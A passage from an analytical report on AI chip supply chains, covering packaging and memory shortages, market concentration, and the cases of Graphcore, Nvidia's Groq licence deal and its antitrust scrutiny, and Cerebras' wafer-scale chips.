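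A newcomer can add to supply if it uses less of the scarce input for the same amount of computing, or if it buys from a different supplier. Designs that rely on on-chip memory (SRAM) can avoid both HBM and CoWoS, though they still need wafers. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Cambricon's chips, so Cambricon isn't taking capacity from TSMC's customers. More chip designers may also encourage suppliers to expand, but large orders from Nvidia have the same effect.

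These shared suppliers perform steps that are chokepoints, so dependent on a few firms that losing one step would stop everything after it. Some losses would take effect sooner than others. If TSMC's packaging lines closed, most deliveries of new accelerators would end within about two months, the time from packaging to shipment. If ASML closed, chipmakers could keep using their existing EUV machines for as long as they could maintain them, but they couldn't add new ones. Memory lies somewhere in between because two of the three suppliers would remain if one closed, though losing the largest would remove more than half of the world's supply.

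### Shortages and advance purchases in 2026

TSMC roughly quintupled its CoWoS capacity between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to about 70,000 wafers a month, and analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026. But in July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC was rumored to be heading for at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), but the equipment for that expansion takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

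By September the shortage also covered TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers, though wafers had been fairly easy to get in 2025. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, while Amazon had obtained more 3-nanometre wafers after taping out more AI chip designs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* projects that AI will account for 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027, and calls TSMC a "kingmaker" among the customers competing for it.

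Memory remained a problem as well, to judge by the reported offers from large customers to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

Nvidia has reserved much of this supply in advance. It booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Its total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, as secwatch.observer reports from the company's November 2026 filing. (Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives $540 billion, but that includes commitments to customers.)

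Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter. At its gross margin of about 75%, the products it sold cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. Nvidia is growing fast and will probably use them up much sooner. The increase in commitments that quarter was more than six times the $17 billion that venture investors put into AI chip companies in all of 2025. A startup can't offer TSMC or SK Hynix a comparable commitment to secure supply.

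Large competitors have better prospects. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). Total capacity is growing quickly, so Nvidia could receive more packaging than before even with a smaller share.

### Concentration and market power

A high index doesn't prove that a firm can charge whatever it likes. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that a broad market figure may not match the choices buyers have. Defining the market differently can even reverse a trend. Several studies found that American industries had become more concentrated since the 1980s or 1990s, but Benkard and colleagues, whom Akimitsu also cites, found that the median index fell between 1994 and 2019 when they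 defined products narrowly.

Akimitsu answers that each step in the AI supply chain already has a narrow boundary, because buyers have few or no substitutes for it. For example, extra memory can't replace missing packaging. This argument is convincing for EUV machines, since a designer that wants the finest patterns has no alternative to them.

It is less convincing for packaging. CoWoS is TSMC's name for its method, so defining the market by CoWoS almost automatically gives TSMC a high share. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB, and the packaging companies ASE and Amkor are expanding too. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage is already pushing orders to other foundries and packagers. If the market included all of these, the index would be lower than 8,100. But many customers still prefer to wait for TSMC, so they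 evidently don't see the alternatives as equally good.

TSMC's prices give some direct evidence of its market power. Its chief executive told Apple, long its most important customer, to accept the largest price rise in years, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible further rise for CoWoS packaging. But prices also rise in competitive markets when supply is short, and the long queue suggests that TSMC charges less than some customers would pay. One possible reason is that TSMC also depends on Nvidia, which takes more than half of its CoWoS capacity.

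Even a large price rise for packaging would hardly affect the price of an accelerator. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics, that a small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

Epoch AI estimates that the supply of CoWoS packaging in 2025 was about 600,000 wafers, at no more than $17,000 each, or roughly $10 billion in total. A 20% price increase would add $2 billion. Nvidia alone earned $111 billion from AI computing products in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, so buyers could easily absorb the increase, but not the loss of the packaging itself. Availability matters even more relative to price for gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in amounts too small to affect a chip's cost. China produces about 99% of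 the world's supply and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

The largest visible markup is at the design step, even though its concentration index is much lower than packaging's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce, including what TSMC and the memory makers charge. Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Some of the difference pays for research and software, but a markup this large leaves plenty of room for a competitor to charge less.

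In a shortage, however, such a competitor may not lower prices by much, because the number of accelerators would hardly change and buyers would still bid for all of them. More designers would also be bidding for the same wafers, memory and packaging, so a good part of Nvidia's profit would probably go to TSMC and the memory makers instead of to chip buyers.

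## Graphcore: large funding and few sales

The British company Graphcore tried to undercut Nvidia, claiming in 2020 that its machines could handle one kind of training for less than a tenth of what Nvidia's cost. That December, it raised about $220 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion, in one of the year's largest funding rounds for a chip company. Its revenue in 2022 was $2.7 million. The Japanese group SoftBank bought the company in July 2024.

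### Many small cores

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016, after selling an earlier chip company to Nvidia. They called their processor an intelligence processing unit (IPU). The 2020 version has 1,472 cores, each with about 0.6 megabytes of its own on-chip memory (SRAM), for a total of 900 megabytes. Each core runs its own programs, up to six at a time, on the data it holds. In a GPU, groups of arithmetic units carry out the same instruction together and draw on a large shared memory outside the processor.

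The cores work in rounds. In each round, according to Graphcore's slides, every core computes on its own data, waits for the others to finish, and then exchanges results with them. The slowest core delays the others, so the software has to divide the work evenly in advance.

The benefit is very fast memory. Each chip in the 2022 version, called Bow, reads its memory at 65,000 gigabytes a second by Graphcore's figures, more than six times the rate of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on Nvidia's later Blackwell chips. In *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*, Peddie considers the design well suited to sparse models, in which many weights are zero and a GPU wastes time multiplying by them.

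Graphcore also wanted to take language-model work from Nvidia. According to The Next Platform (2020), the chip's 900 megabytes of memory was "enough to hold large models inside the processor", and for many models of the time it was. The larger version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, has about 340 million weights, which take up 680 megabytes at two bytes each. But OpenAI had announced GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, only weeks before Graphcore's chip came out. Those weights take up 350 gigabytes, so they would fill 389 IPUs and leave no memory for the calculations.

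Toon knew that customers wanted to run such models, and Graphcore designed its system to link up to 64,000 chips. However, each chip's links carried only 320 gigabytes a second, about 1/200 of the speed of Bow's own memory. Dividing a model among hundreds of chips therefore added a lot of communication time, although the slowdown was much less than 200-fold because the weights could stay in place while intermediate results crossed the links. Graphcore also offered up to 256 gigabytes of external memory for every four chips, but this memory was slower, so relying on it gave up much of the IPU's advantage. Bow still had 900 megabytes per chip in 2022, the year Nvidia introduced the H100 with 80 gigabytes.

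### The 2020 comparison with Nvidia

Graphcore said at the launch that its chips were up to 16 times faster than Nvidia's, based on the best result from its own tests. *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip* (Kahn, 2020) describes another test, in which an image-classification model was trained. By Graphcore's account, a customer would need eight of its four-chip machines, at a cost of $259,000, to get the same result as 16 of Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX systems, at about $3 million.

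This test therefore compared 32 IPUs with 128 GPUs. The IPU system was nearly twelve times cheaper because each IPU did the work of four GPUs and cost about $8,100, compared with $23,400 per GPU, including the machine around the chips. Only the first advantage is a claim about engineering, since the second depends on pricing and a startup may charge little to attract its first customers. The comparison also ignored the cost of adapting software to a new chip, and results from an image model are weak evidence about language models, for which the IPU's small memory mattered most.

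Outside assessments were less favourable. XPU.pub (2024), a site that covers processors, judged that the IPU was faster and more power-efficient than Nvidia's chips of the time on some workloads, but not significantly better overall. An AI researcher who had worked closely with Graphcore told Turing Post that the IPU was superior "in certain cases". Customers would have had to test their own models to see whether they would benefit.

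### Revenue, losses and the sale

In 2019, Toon predicted that Graphcore would reach $1 billion in revenue by 2024, according to Sifted's *Graphcore — bought by SoftBank for $600m+ — made $4m in revenue in 2023* (2024). XPU.pub's *SoftBank Acquires Beleaguered Graphcore* reports that revenue was $10 million in 2019 and never reached that level again before the sale. UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen* (2023) describes accounts showing revenue of $5 million in 2021 and $2.7 million in 2022, when Graphcore made a pre-tax loss of $204.6 million. Revenue recovered only to $4 million in 2023. Graphcore had raised about $700 million in all.

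Graphcore's sales depended heavily on a few large customers. Microsoft had invested in Graphcore and offered its chips through the Azure cloud, but the deal fell through, according to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*. Graphcore attributed its 2022 drop in revenue to lower hardware sales to "key strategic customers". Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore* reports that US export controls also forced the company to leave China in 2023, where it had hoped to grow. Graphcore was one of Nvidia's few challengers and had much less other revenue than Nvidia to offset the loss of that market.

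Graphcore lost about $184 million in 2021, so its losses over two years came to $389 million. It had $444 million in cash at the start of those two years. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote down its stake in 2023, which discouraged other investors from investing more. By then, Graphcore had cut a fifth of its staff and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, according to insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024). The Norwegian team had developed the system for linking IPUs, which Graphcore needed for large models.

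SoftBank didn't disclose what it paid for Graphcore. Most estimates are between $500 million and $600 million, and Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites sources who said only that the price was less than the nearly $700 million invested in the company. A price of $600 million would be about a fifth of Graphcore's 2020 valuation.

### Software written for Nvidia

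Many of the programs that Graphcore's potential customers used depended on Nvidia's CUDA, which includes a programming language, tools, and libraries of fast routines for common calculations. Most AI researchers don't write CUDA code directly. They use a framework such as PyTorch to describe a neural network in a few lines of code, and on an Nvidia machine PyTorch calls CUDA routines to do the arithmetic.

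In principle, another chip company can supply its own routines underneath PyTorch without researchers having to change their code. Graphcore tried to do this with software called Poplar. But the company had to provide a fast routine for every operation its customers used, and researchers kept inventing new operations. Some researchers also wrote their own CUDA routines to speed up a model, and a programmer had to rewrite these before they would run on an IPU.

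The IPU's design made this work harder because the software had to fit each model into 1,472 small memories and plan the exchanges between them. Graphcore offered a tool for analysing and improving a model's memory use, so the software evidently didn't always manage memory well by itself. The researcher who spoke to Turing Post found it much easier to develop software for Nvidia's GPUs and considered this Nvidia's main advantage.

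A buyer gains from switching only if

saving on hardware > cost of moving the software

By Graphcore's own figures, a customer would have saved about $2.7 million on the image-classification system. That would pay an engineer for nine years at, say, $300,000 a year. A laboratory that needed one system and changed its models often could easily spend that much adapting its software. A hyperscaler buying a hundred systems would save a hundred times as much without needing a hundred times as many engineers. Large buyers were therefore the most likely to switch, so losing Microsoft was especially harmful.

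Lock-in also reinforces itself, because CUDA's larger user base finds more faults and publishes more code, which attracts more users. Graphcore had to make up for its smaller user base with its own staff while it was cutting jobs. The Dutch cloud company HyperAI, which had once thought Graphcore might be better than Nvidia, sued Graphcore in March 2024 for breach of contract. HyperAI complained that technical support was unavailable and became an Nvidia partner instead.

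### Spreading the cost of a design

A chip costs about the same to design whether the company sells a thousand or a million of them. With F as the design cost, n as the number sold and c as the cost of manufacturing each one,

average cost per chip = F/n + c

The table shows the design cost per chip, F/n, on the 7-nanometre process Graphcore used for its 2020 chip. It uses Burke's estimate for F first, then SemiAnalysis' lower range for startups.

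| Chips sold | At $300 million | At $50–75 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $5,000–7,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $300 | $50–75 |

Spread over 10,000 chips, the design cost in Burke's estimate is almost four times the roughly $8,100 price per chip that Graphcore's 2020 comparison implies. Even the lower estimate leaves only $600 to $3,100 per chip for manufacturing and everything else. At a million chips, design adds little to the cost of each chip. Nvidia sold over four million Hopper chips, while Graphcore's entire 2022 revenue was equivalent to selling about 330 IPUs at the 2020 price.

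Burke's $300 million is probably too high for Graphcore. The company had raised a little over $700 million by the end of 2020 and still had $444 million. Even allowing for its early sales, it had therefore spent less than $300 million on everything, including two generations of chips and their software. It lost more than that over the next two years, so the yearly cost of engineers, software and customer support was a bigger burden than the original design. To cover the 2022 loss at $8,100 a chip, Graphcore would have had to sell another 25,000 chips that year, even if they had cost nothing to make.

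### Whether Graphcore chose the wrong design

These barriers may matter less than they seem if the IPU was a poor choice. XPU.pub wrote that the design didn't suit the ever-larger models that customers were running. Turing Post reported that former employees blamed both bad luck and poor strategy. High fixed costs also can't explain why customers didn't want the chip, especially since Graphcore offered it for much less than a GPU.

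The best evidence for this explanation is Graphcore's 2023 revenue. Customers badly wanted an alternative to Nvidia by then, mostly for large language models, and buyers in a shortage will put up with some awkward software if the chip does what they need. Graphcore still sold only $4 million worth of products that year.

The memory problem explains the earlier years less well. Revenue had already halved between 2019 and 2021, when many customers still used models that fitted on one or a few IPUs. Cerebras, which also relied on on-chip memory and couldn't use CUDA, had about nine times Graphcore's revenue in 2022, though its sales were also small.

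Software and the lack of a clear overall advantage therefore probably explain most of the weak sales up to 2021. The small memory probably became the larger problem later, as language models grew. Fixed costs made all these problems much harder to solve. If one generation disappoints, Nvidia can pay for a new design out of the sales of its other chips, but Graphcore needed new money from investors, who could see that its last chip hadn't sold.

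### Graphcore under SoftBank

SoftBank has since provided that money. It put $457 million into Graphcore in April 2026, and a person familiar with both companies said more would follow that year, according to Digital Today. The April payment equals almost two-thirds of all that Graphcore raised as an independent company, and would cover more than two years of losses at the 2022 rate.

Graphcore also plans to invest $1.3 billion in India over ten years and hire 500 engineers there in the first two, according to Outlook Business' *Graphcore to Invest $1.3Bn in India, Opens First Bengaluru Office*. TSMC will still make Graphcore's chips. Toon, who announced the plan, has since left to start a venture capital firm, and Marcus McElroy now runs the company.

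In November 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, which designs server processors, for $6.5 billion. SoftBank Group's *2026年３月期 決算短信* (2026), its results for the year to March 2026, places Graphcore in a new "AI computing" division with Ampere and Arm, the British chip designer that SoftBank controls. Peddie reports that Graphcore and Ampere are jointly developing a chip called Izanagi. SoftBank planned to use it in 2026 in data centres for Stargate, the $500 billion project it announced with OpenAI and Oracle.

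Peddie argues that this gives Graphcore a guaranteed customer, because SoftBank "controls both sides of that transaction". This seems too strong, since OpenAI and Oracle are also partners in Stargate and could prefer other chips. Still, a parent company that buys in volume could help with both barriers by spreading the design cost over many more chips and paying only once to adapt its own software.

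Investors are also still funding independent British chip companies. According to *Europe's AI chip moment* (Harold, 2026), Fractile, which puts memory directly above the processor to make the memory both fast and large, raised $720 million in November 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. That round is slightly more than Graphcore raised in its eight years of independence, and Fractile doesn't expect its first commercial chips until 2027.

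## Groq and its 2025 licence deal with Nvidia

Groq, a Californian startup, put even less memory on each chip than Graphcore did, about 230 megabytes compared with 900, but its investors did far better. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay about $17 billion for a licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and other leading staff. That is as much as venture investors put into all AI chip companies that year. The US Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia chose this kind of deal to avoid a merger review. (Groq has no connection with Grok, xAI's chatbot.)

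### A schedule fixed in advance

Jonathan Ross, one of the engineers behind Google's first AI chip, co-founded Groq in 2016. Groq calls its processor a language processing unit (LPU), but it designed the chip before the boom in language models and originally named it the Tensor Streaming Processor.

Most processors do some of their scheduling while a program runs, such as choosing which core may use a shared connection next, so the same step can take longer at some times than at others. Groq moved this scheduling to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. *ADSEQ* (2025), which compares AI chips on brain simulations, describes how Groq's compiler schedules every instruction and every movement of data before the program starts. *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023) reports that the schedule also covers the links between Groq's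 chips.

The links matter because Groq holds all of a model's weights in on-chip memory (SRAM), and a large model needs a lot of chips:

chips needed ≥ number of weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory per chip

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70,000 megabytes at one byte per weight, so it needs 305 chips with 230 megabytes each. At two bytes per weight, it needs 609. Patel and Singh report that a Llama model of this size runs on about 576 of Groq's chips, which fill nine racks. These chips hold 132 gigabytes in total, so Groq can't have stored every weight at two bytes, which would take 140 gigabytes. At one byte, about 62 gigabytes would be left for everything else, including the running record of each conversation, which can grow to 43 gigabytes. The system therefore has room for many short conversations but very few long ones.

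In return, each chip reads its memory very quickly, at about 80,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read all 230 megabytes in 3 microseconds. Even if 305 chips took turns, they would read the whole model in under a millisecond. A single Blackwell-generation GPU would need at least 7 milliseconds at the same precision.

Patel and Singh put the actual speed at about 300 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times that of an H100. Each token therefore takes 3.3 milliseconds, most of which is spent on something other than reading weights, such as passing intermediate results from chip to chip. The fixed schedule helps with this because the compiler has already determined when each result will arrive, so the next chip can use it at once without checking. An operator can narrow the gap by dividing a model among several GPUs, which together read the weights faster than one.

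The main drawback of Groq's design is the amount of silicon it needs. One H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, has room for the same 70 gigabytes of weights. Groq's first chip measures 25 by 29 millimetres, so a standard wafer yields about 70, and one copy of the model takes about eight wafers. An operator can justify this only if many customers pay to use the same model. *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025) adds that the design is less flexible when model architectures change and is hard to scale to very large models. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need more than 4,300 of these chips.

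Groq avoided the steps in the supply chain where capacity is scarcest. Its first chip uses a 14-nanometre process, several generations older than the TSMC processes now in short supply, and needs no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. In 2023, Groq chose Samsung's 4-nanometre process for its next-generation chip, so it still didn't have to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers.

Groq also avoided much of the software problem that hurt Graphcore. Customers of its cloud service, GroqCloud, send text to a model that already runs on Groq's chips, so they don't have to program the chips or adapt any CUDA code. In August 2024, six months after GroqCloud opened, investors valued Groq at $2.8 billion, the same as Graphcore in 2020.

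### What Nvidia paid for

Groq announced the deal on 24 December 2025. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, so Groq may also license it to others. Ross moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff.

Press reports put the price of the deal at $20 billion. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) puts it at $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The press figure may be higher because it included future pay for the staff who moved. By late July 2026, Nvidia had less than $1 billion left to pay (Nvidia, 2026). The $17 billion equals about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit in the financial year of the deal.

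Nvidia bought no shares in Groq and none of its existing products or customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, which is the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nvidia attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development.

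Under Nvidia's stated accounting policy, goodwill arises when it acquires a business rather than a set of assets. Nvidia therefore treated the deal as the acquisition of a business in its accounts. Merger law defines acquisitions separately, so this doesn't settle the legal question, but it makes the deal harder to describe as an ordinary licence.

Groq still exists and continued to operate GroqCloud after the deal, with Simon Edwards as its new chief executive. In May 2026, it was reportedly raising $650 million from existing investors to become a cloud company for inference. It would then compete mainly with firms that rent out computing power, and much less with Nvidia. In theory, another chip company could license Groq's designs and compete with Nvidia, but it would lack most of the people who understand those designs best.

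### Groq's chips as an addition to Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia announced its first product from the deal, the Groq 3 LPX, on 16 March 2026, less than three months after the deal. Its chip, the LP30, has 512 megabytes of on-chip memory and reads it at 150,000 gigabytes a second, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* (2026). Samsung makes the chip on its 4-nanometre process. Nvidia wrote in August, when the product was in full production, that a rack can include 256 of the chips. Such a rack has 131 gigabytes of on-chip memory, almost exactly as much as nine racks of Groq's first chip.

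ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* explains that Nvidia sells the technology as whole racks and doesn't plan to put single LPUs in smaller machines. The racks work alongside Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and both kinds of chip compute part of every layer of a model. The GPUs provide large amounts of HBM, and the LPUs provide fast SRAM. This fits Ma and Patterson's argument that language models had become too large for designs with only on-chip memory.

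The pairing also changes how Groq's technology affects competition. Customers who bought Groq's own systems could buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, whereas the LPX gives them a reason to buy more.

Nvidia can't have designed the LP30 from scratch in three months, since a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. Groq must have done nearly all of the work before the deal, and could probably have released a similar chip on its own, though without Nvidia's GPUs to pair with the chip or Nvidia's money to order large quantities. 3DTested reports that Nvidia dropped one of its own planned chips to make room for the new product, so the product isn't purely an addition to supply.

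### Why a licence can avoid merger review

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must first notify the authorities, who then have time to investigate and, if necessary, go to court to stop it. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that antitrust law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands. Buying Groq's shares would have given Nvidia control. A non-exclusive licence doesn't, and engineers are free to change employers. The licence and the hiring each look like a normal business decision, even if together they leave Groq unable to compete as it did before.

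Critics call such a deal a "reverse acquihire". A company hires a startup's staff without buying the startup, whereas in an ordinary acquihire it buys the startup mainly to get the staff. Nvidia had already done a reverse acquihire in September 2025 with Enfabrica, which develops technology for connecting AI chips, at a reported cost of more than $900 million.

Under US regulations, the authorities must disregard any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid the notification duty, and must apply the law to the substance of the transaction, as the US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) pointed out in a letter to Nvidia. To use this rule, the authorities would need evidence that Nvidia intended to avoid notification, and would have to show that the deal was in substance a merger. The accounts support the second point, since most of the price was for the workforce. Nvidia can answer that Groq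 kept its customers, its cloud service and the right to license its designs. The senators asked Nvidia why it hadn't simply bought Groq.

Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm suggests why it may have wanted to avoid a merger review of the Groq deal. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy the British chip designer from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its processor designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors, and regulators worried that Nvidia could use the designs to hold those competitors back. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later, almost a year and a half after announcing it. In the Groq deal, Nvidia had paid the first $13 billion within about a month. Even if Nvidia expected to win a review, it had good reason to avoid the delay, because Groq's engineers could have left and its technology could have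 aged in the meantime.

Intel's purchase of Habana Labs in 2019 raised fewer concerns for competition, although Intel bought the whole company for $2 billion. Intel was a challenger in AI accelerators and had a strong incentive to use Habana's technology against Nvidia. It sold Habana's chips under the name Gaudi, but Epoch AI still counts Intel among the minor designers. Blocking Nvidia from acquiring a startup therefore doesn't guarantee that another owner will turn it into a strong competitor.

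A merger review of the Groq deal would also have had to look beyond market shares. If two firms with shares s₁ and s₂ merge, the concentration index rises by

10,000 × 2 × s₁ × s₂

If Groq had supplied 1% of the world's AI computing power, which is probably generous, and Nvidia 65%, a full merger would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by 130 points, from about 4,550 to 4,680. Most of the possible harm lies in the loss of sales that Groq might later have taken from Nvidia, which the index doesn't measure.

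### Inquiries in the United States and abroad

The Justice Department opened its inquiry shortly after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites a New York Times report of 9 September. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, which would be difficult anyway because no authority can make engineers return to a former employer. A fine could discourage other companies from using the same structure if it were large compared with the value of avoiding a review.

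The FTC shares responsibility for mergers with the Justice Department. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, announced on 16 January 2026 that it would investigate such hiring deals by large technology companies, as Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) noted in a letter to both agencies.

Nvidia also faces questions from foreign authorities on other matters. It disclosed in its August 2026 filing that the French competition authority was asking whether gaming and data centre GPUs are separate product categories. Earlier inquiries in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom looked at whether Nvidia tied its chips to its software or gave favoured customers better access to the chips.

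China's inquiry shows that a merger review can affect a company years after a purchase. Chinese regulators had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, the networking company, with conditions. In September 2025, they preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken those conditions by offering Chinese customers weaker products, which it did to comply with US export controls. They could fine Nvidia or restrict its networking business in China. The inquiry was partly a move in a trade dispute, but merger conditions can also protect competition. Regulators reviewing the Groq deal might, for example, have required Nvidia to sell LPUs to customers who use other companies' GPUs. Because Nvidia avoided a review, it accepted no such conditions.

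### Fewer rivals or more investment

PitchBook analyst Burke expected in 2020 that established companies would buy most AI chip startups. Each acquisition can reduce competition by removing a rival, but the hope of being bought out may also increase it by persuading investors to fund other startups.

Warren and Blumenthal argue that the Groq deal removed a rival in inference, where Nvidia's position was weaker than in training. They cite Groq's claim that its chips use up to ten times less energy than GPUs, and an investor's report that customers found them faster and cheaper. Both sources had an interest in praising Groq. Better evidence is that OpenAI was reportedly considering Groq's chips for some inference work, and that the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI then agreed to use 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia, though it still had Cerebras as an alternative.

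Nvidia also had more to protect than any other potential buyer. Its data centre business took in $194 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. If competition had forced it to cut prices by 10%, it would have lost about $19 billion a year in revenue, more than the Groq deal cost. That doesn't prove that Nvidia made the deal to avoid competition. Groq alone couldn't have forced such a cut while chips were so scarce, and Nvidia clearly wanted the technology, which it was selling within months. But a dominant company can afford to pay more for a startup than the technology is worth to anyone else, so promising rivals will often sell to it instead of competing with it.

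On the other side, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that Groq's story shows the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and promoting innovation. The incentive for investors is large. Suppose a startup needs $700 million, about what Graphcore raised, and investors lose it all unless a larger company pays for the startup. Ignoring the founders' share and the years of waiting, investors break even with a 35% chance of a $2 billion sale like Habana's. At $17 billion, they need only about a 4% chance, so a much riskier design could get funding.

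So far, the funding figures don't show a clear effect from the deal. PitchBook counted somewhat less investment in AI chips in the quarter after it than in the one before. Tenstorrent and Fractile raised large rounds later in 2026, but the rapid growth of inference would have attracted money to both companies anyway.

Even if the deal attracted new investors, they don't need Nvidia as the buyer. Intel bought Habana, SoftBank bought Graphcore, and Cerebras went public. Banning only Nvidia from such deals would still let investors sell in these other ways, though probably at lower prices. Investors who hope to sell to Nvidia may also prefer startups whose chips complement its GPUs to those whose chips could replace them.

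The case that the deal weakened competition is therefore stronger than the case that it will increase it. But Groq's design may well provide more AI compute under Nvidia than it would have under an independent Groq. Nvidia can order LPUs from Samsung in quantities that Groq could hardly have paid for, and those chips need neither HBM nor TSMC's packaging. Customers will have to buy that compute from Nvidia, which already supplies most of the rest.

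## Cerebras: foreign money, a few large customers and a stock market listing

Cerebras, like Graphcore and Groq, built its chip around on-chip memory (SRAM), but it reached the stock market as an independent company. Much of the money it needed to do so came from customers. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, supplied 85% of Cerebras' revenue in 2024. G42 also wanted to buy shares, which led to a US national security review that delayed Cerebras' first attempt to go public. By the time Cerebras listed in May 2026, its future sales depended mainly on OpenAI, which had the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing.

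### A whole wafer as one processor

Before Cerebras, the largest known chip measured about 840 square millimetres, according to Cerebras's listing prospectus. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece, and TSMC adds wires across the gaps between the areas that would normally become separate chips. Its current chip, the WSE-3, covers 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times the area of one of the two chips in Nvidia's B200.

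The main obstacle to such a large chip is that every wafer has defects. A common estimate of the share of chips with no defects at all is

share without defects ≈ e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. *Theseus* (2024), a study of wafer-scale chip design, assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, about 45% of chips the size of Nvidia's would have no defects. A chip of 462 square centimetres would have 46 defects on average, and only about one wafer in 10²⁰ would yield a chip with none.

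Cerebras therefore designed a chip that works despite its defects. It has 900,000 small cores, plus spares. Engineers switch off the faulty cores, and extra connections in each row let data travel around them, so the software still has a complete grid to run on. Each core takes up about a twentieth of a square millimetre, so 46 defects would disable roughly 46 cores, or 0.005% of the total. Makers of memory chips had long used spare parts this way, but Cerebras believes it was the first to do so with a processor.

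### The limits of on-chip memory

Each core has its own small memory beside it, which makes the chip faster. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale* (2024) describes the previous version, which had 48 kilobytes per core and used half of its silicon for memory. Cerebras claims that the current chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200, and that its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems on open models. The speed advantage is much smaller than the bandwidth advantage partly because, as with Groq's chips, operators can divide a model among several GPUs and reading the weights is only part of the work.

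The design needs its own software. *WaferLLM* (2025), which presents an inference system for wafer-scale chips, explains that existing language model software assumes a shared memory like a GPU's. On a wafer, each core works from its local memory and passes data across a grid, so the researchers had to devise new methods for the basic multiplications. Cerebras supplies a compiler that translates PyTorch models for its chip without CUDA. Its cloud customers, like Groq's, don't have to program the chip.

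The main drawback of Cerebras' chips is still their limited memory capacity, as *Ouroboros* (2026) notes, and newer manufacturing processes have hardly helped. Between the second and third versions, the number of transistors rose by 54%, from 2.6 trillion to 4 trillion, but the memory grew by only 10%, from 40 to 44 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 23 wafers. Four Nvidia GPUs with 288 gigabytes of HBM each could hold it, though they would answer each user more slowly.

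Cerebras also offers up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, enough for models with 24 trillion weights, according to Patel and Singh. This suits training, where the weights are read once for a large amount of data. It is much less useful for generating text, because fetching all the weights from external memory for every token would give up the chip's bandwidth advantage.

Patel and Singh also point out that Cerebras publishes its chip's peak speed only for sparse arithmetic, which skips multiplications by zero. Without a figure for ordinary arithmetic, it is hard to convert the chips into H100-equivalents or estimate how much they add to the world's compute.

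### Customers and investors from Abu Dhabi

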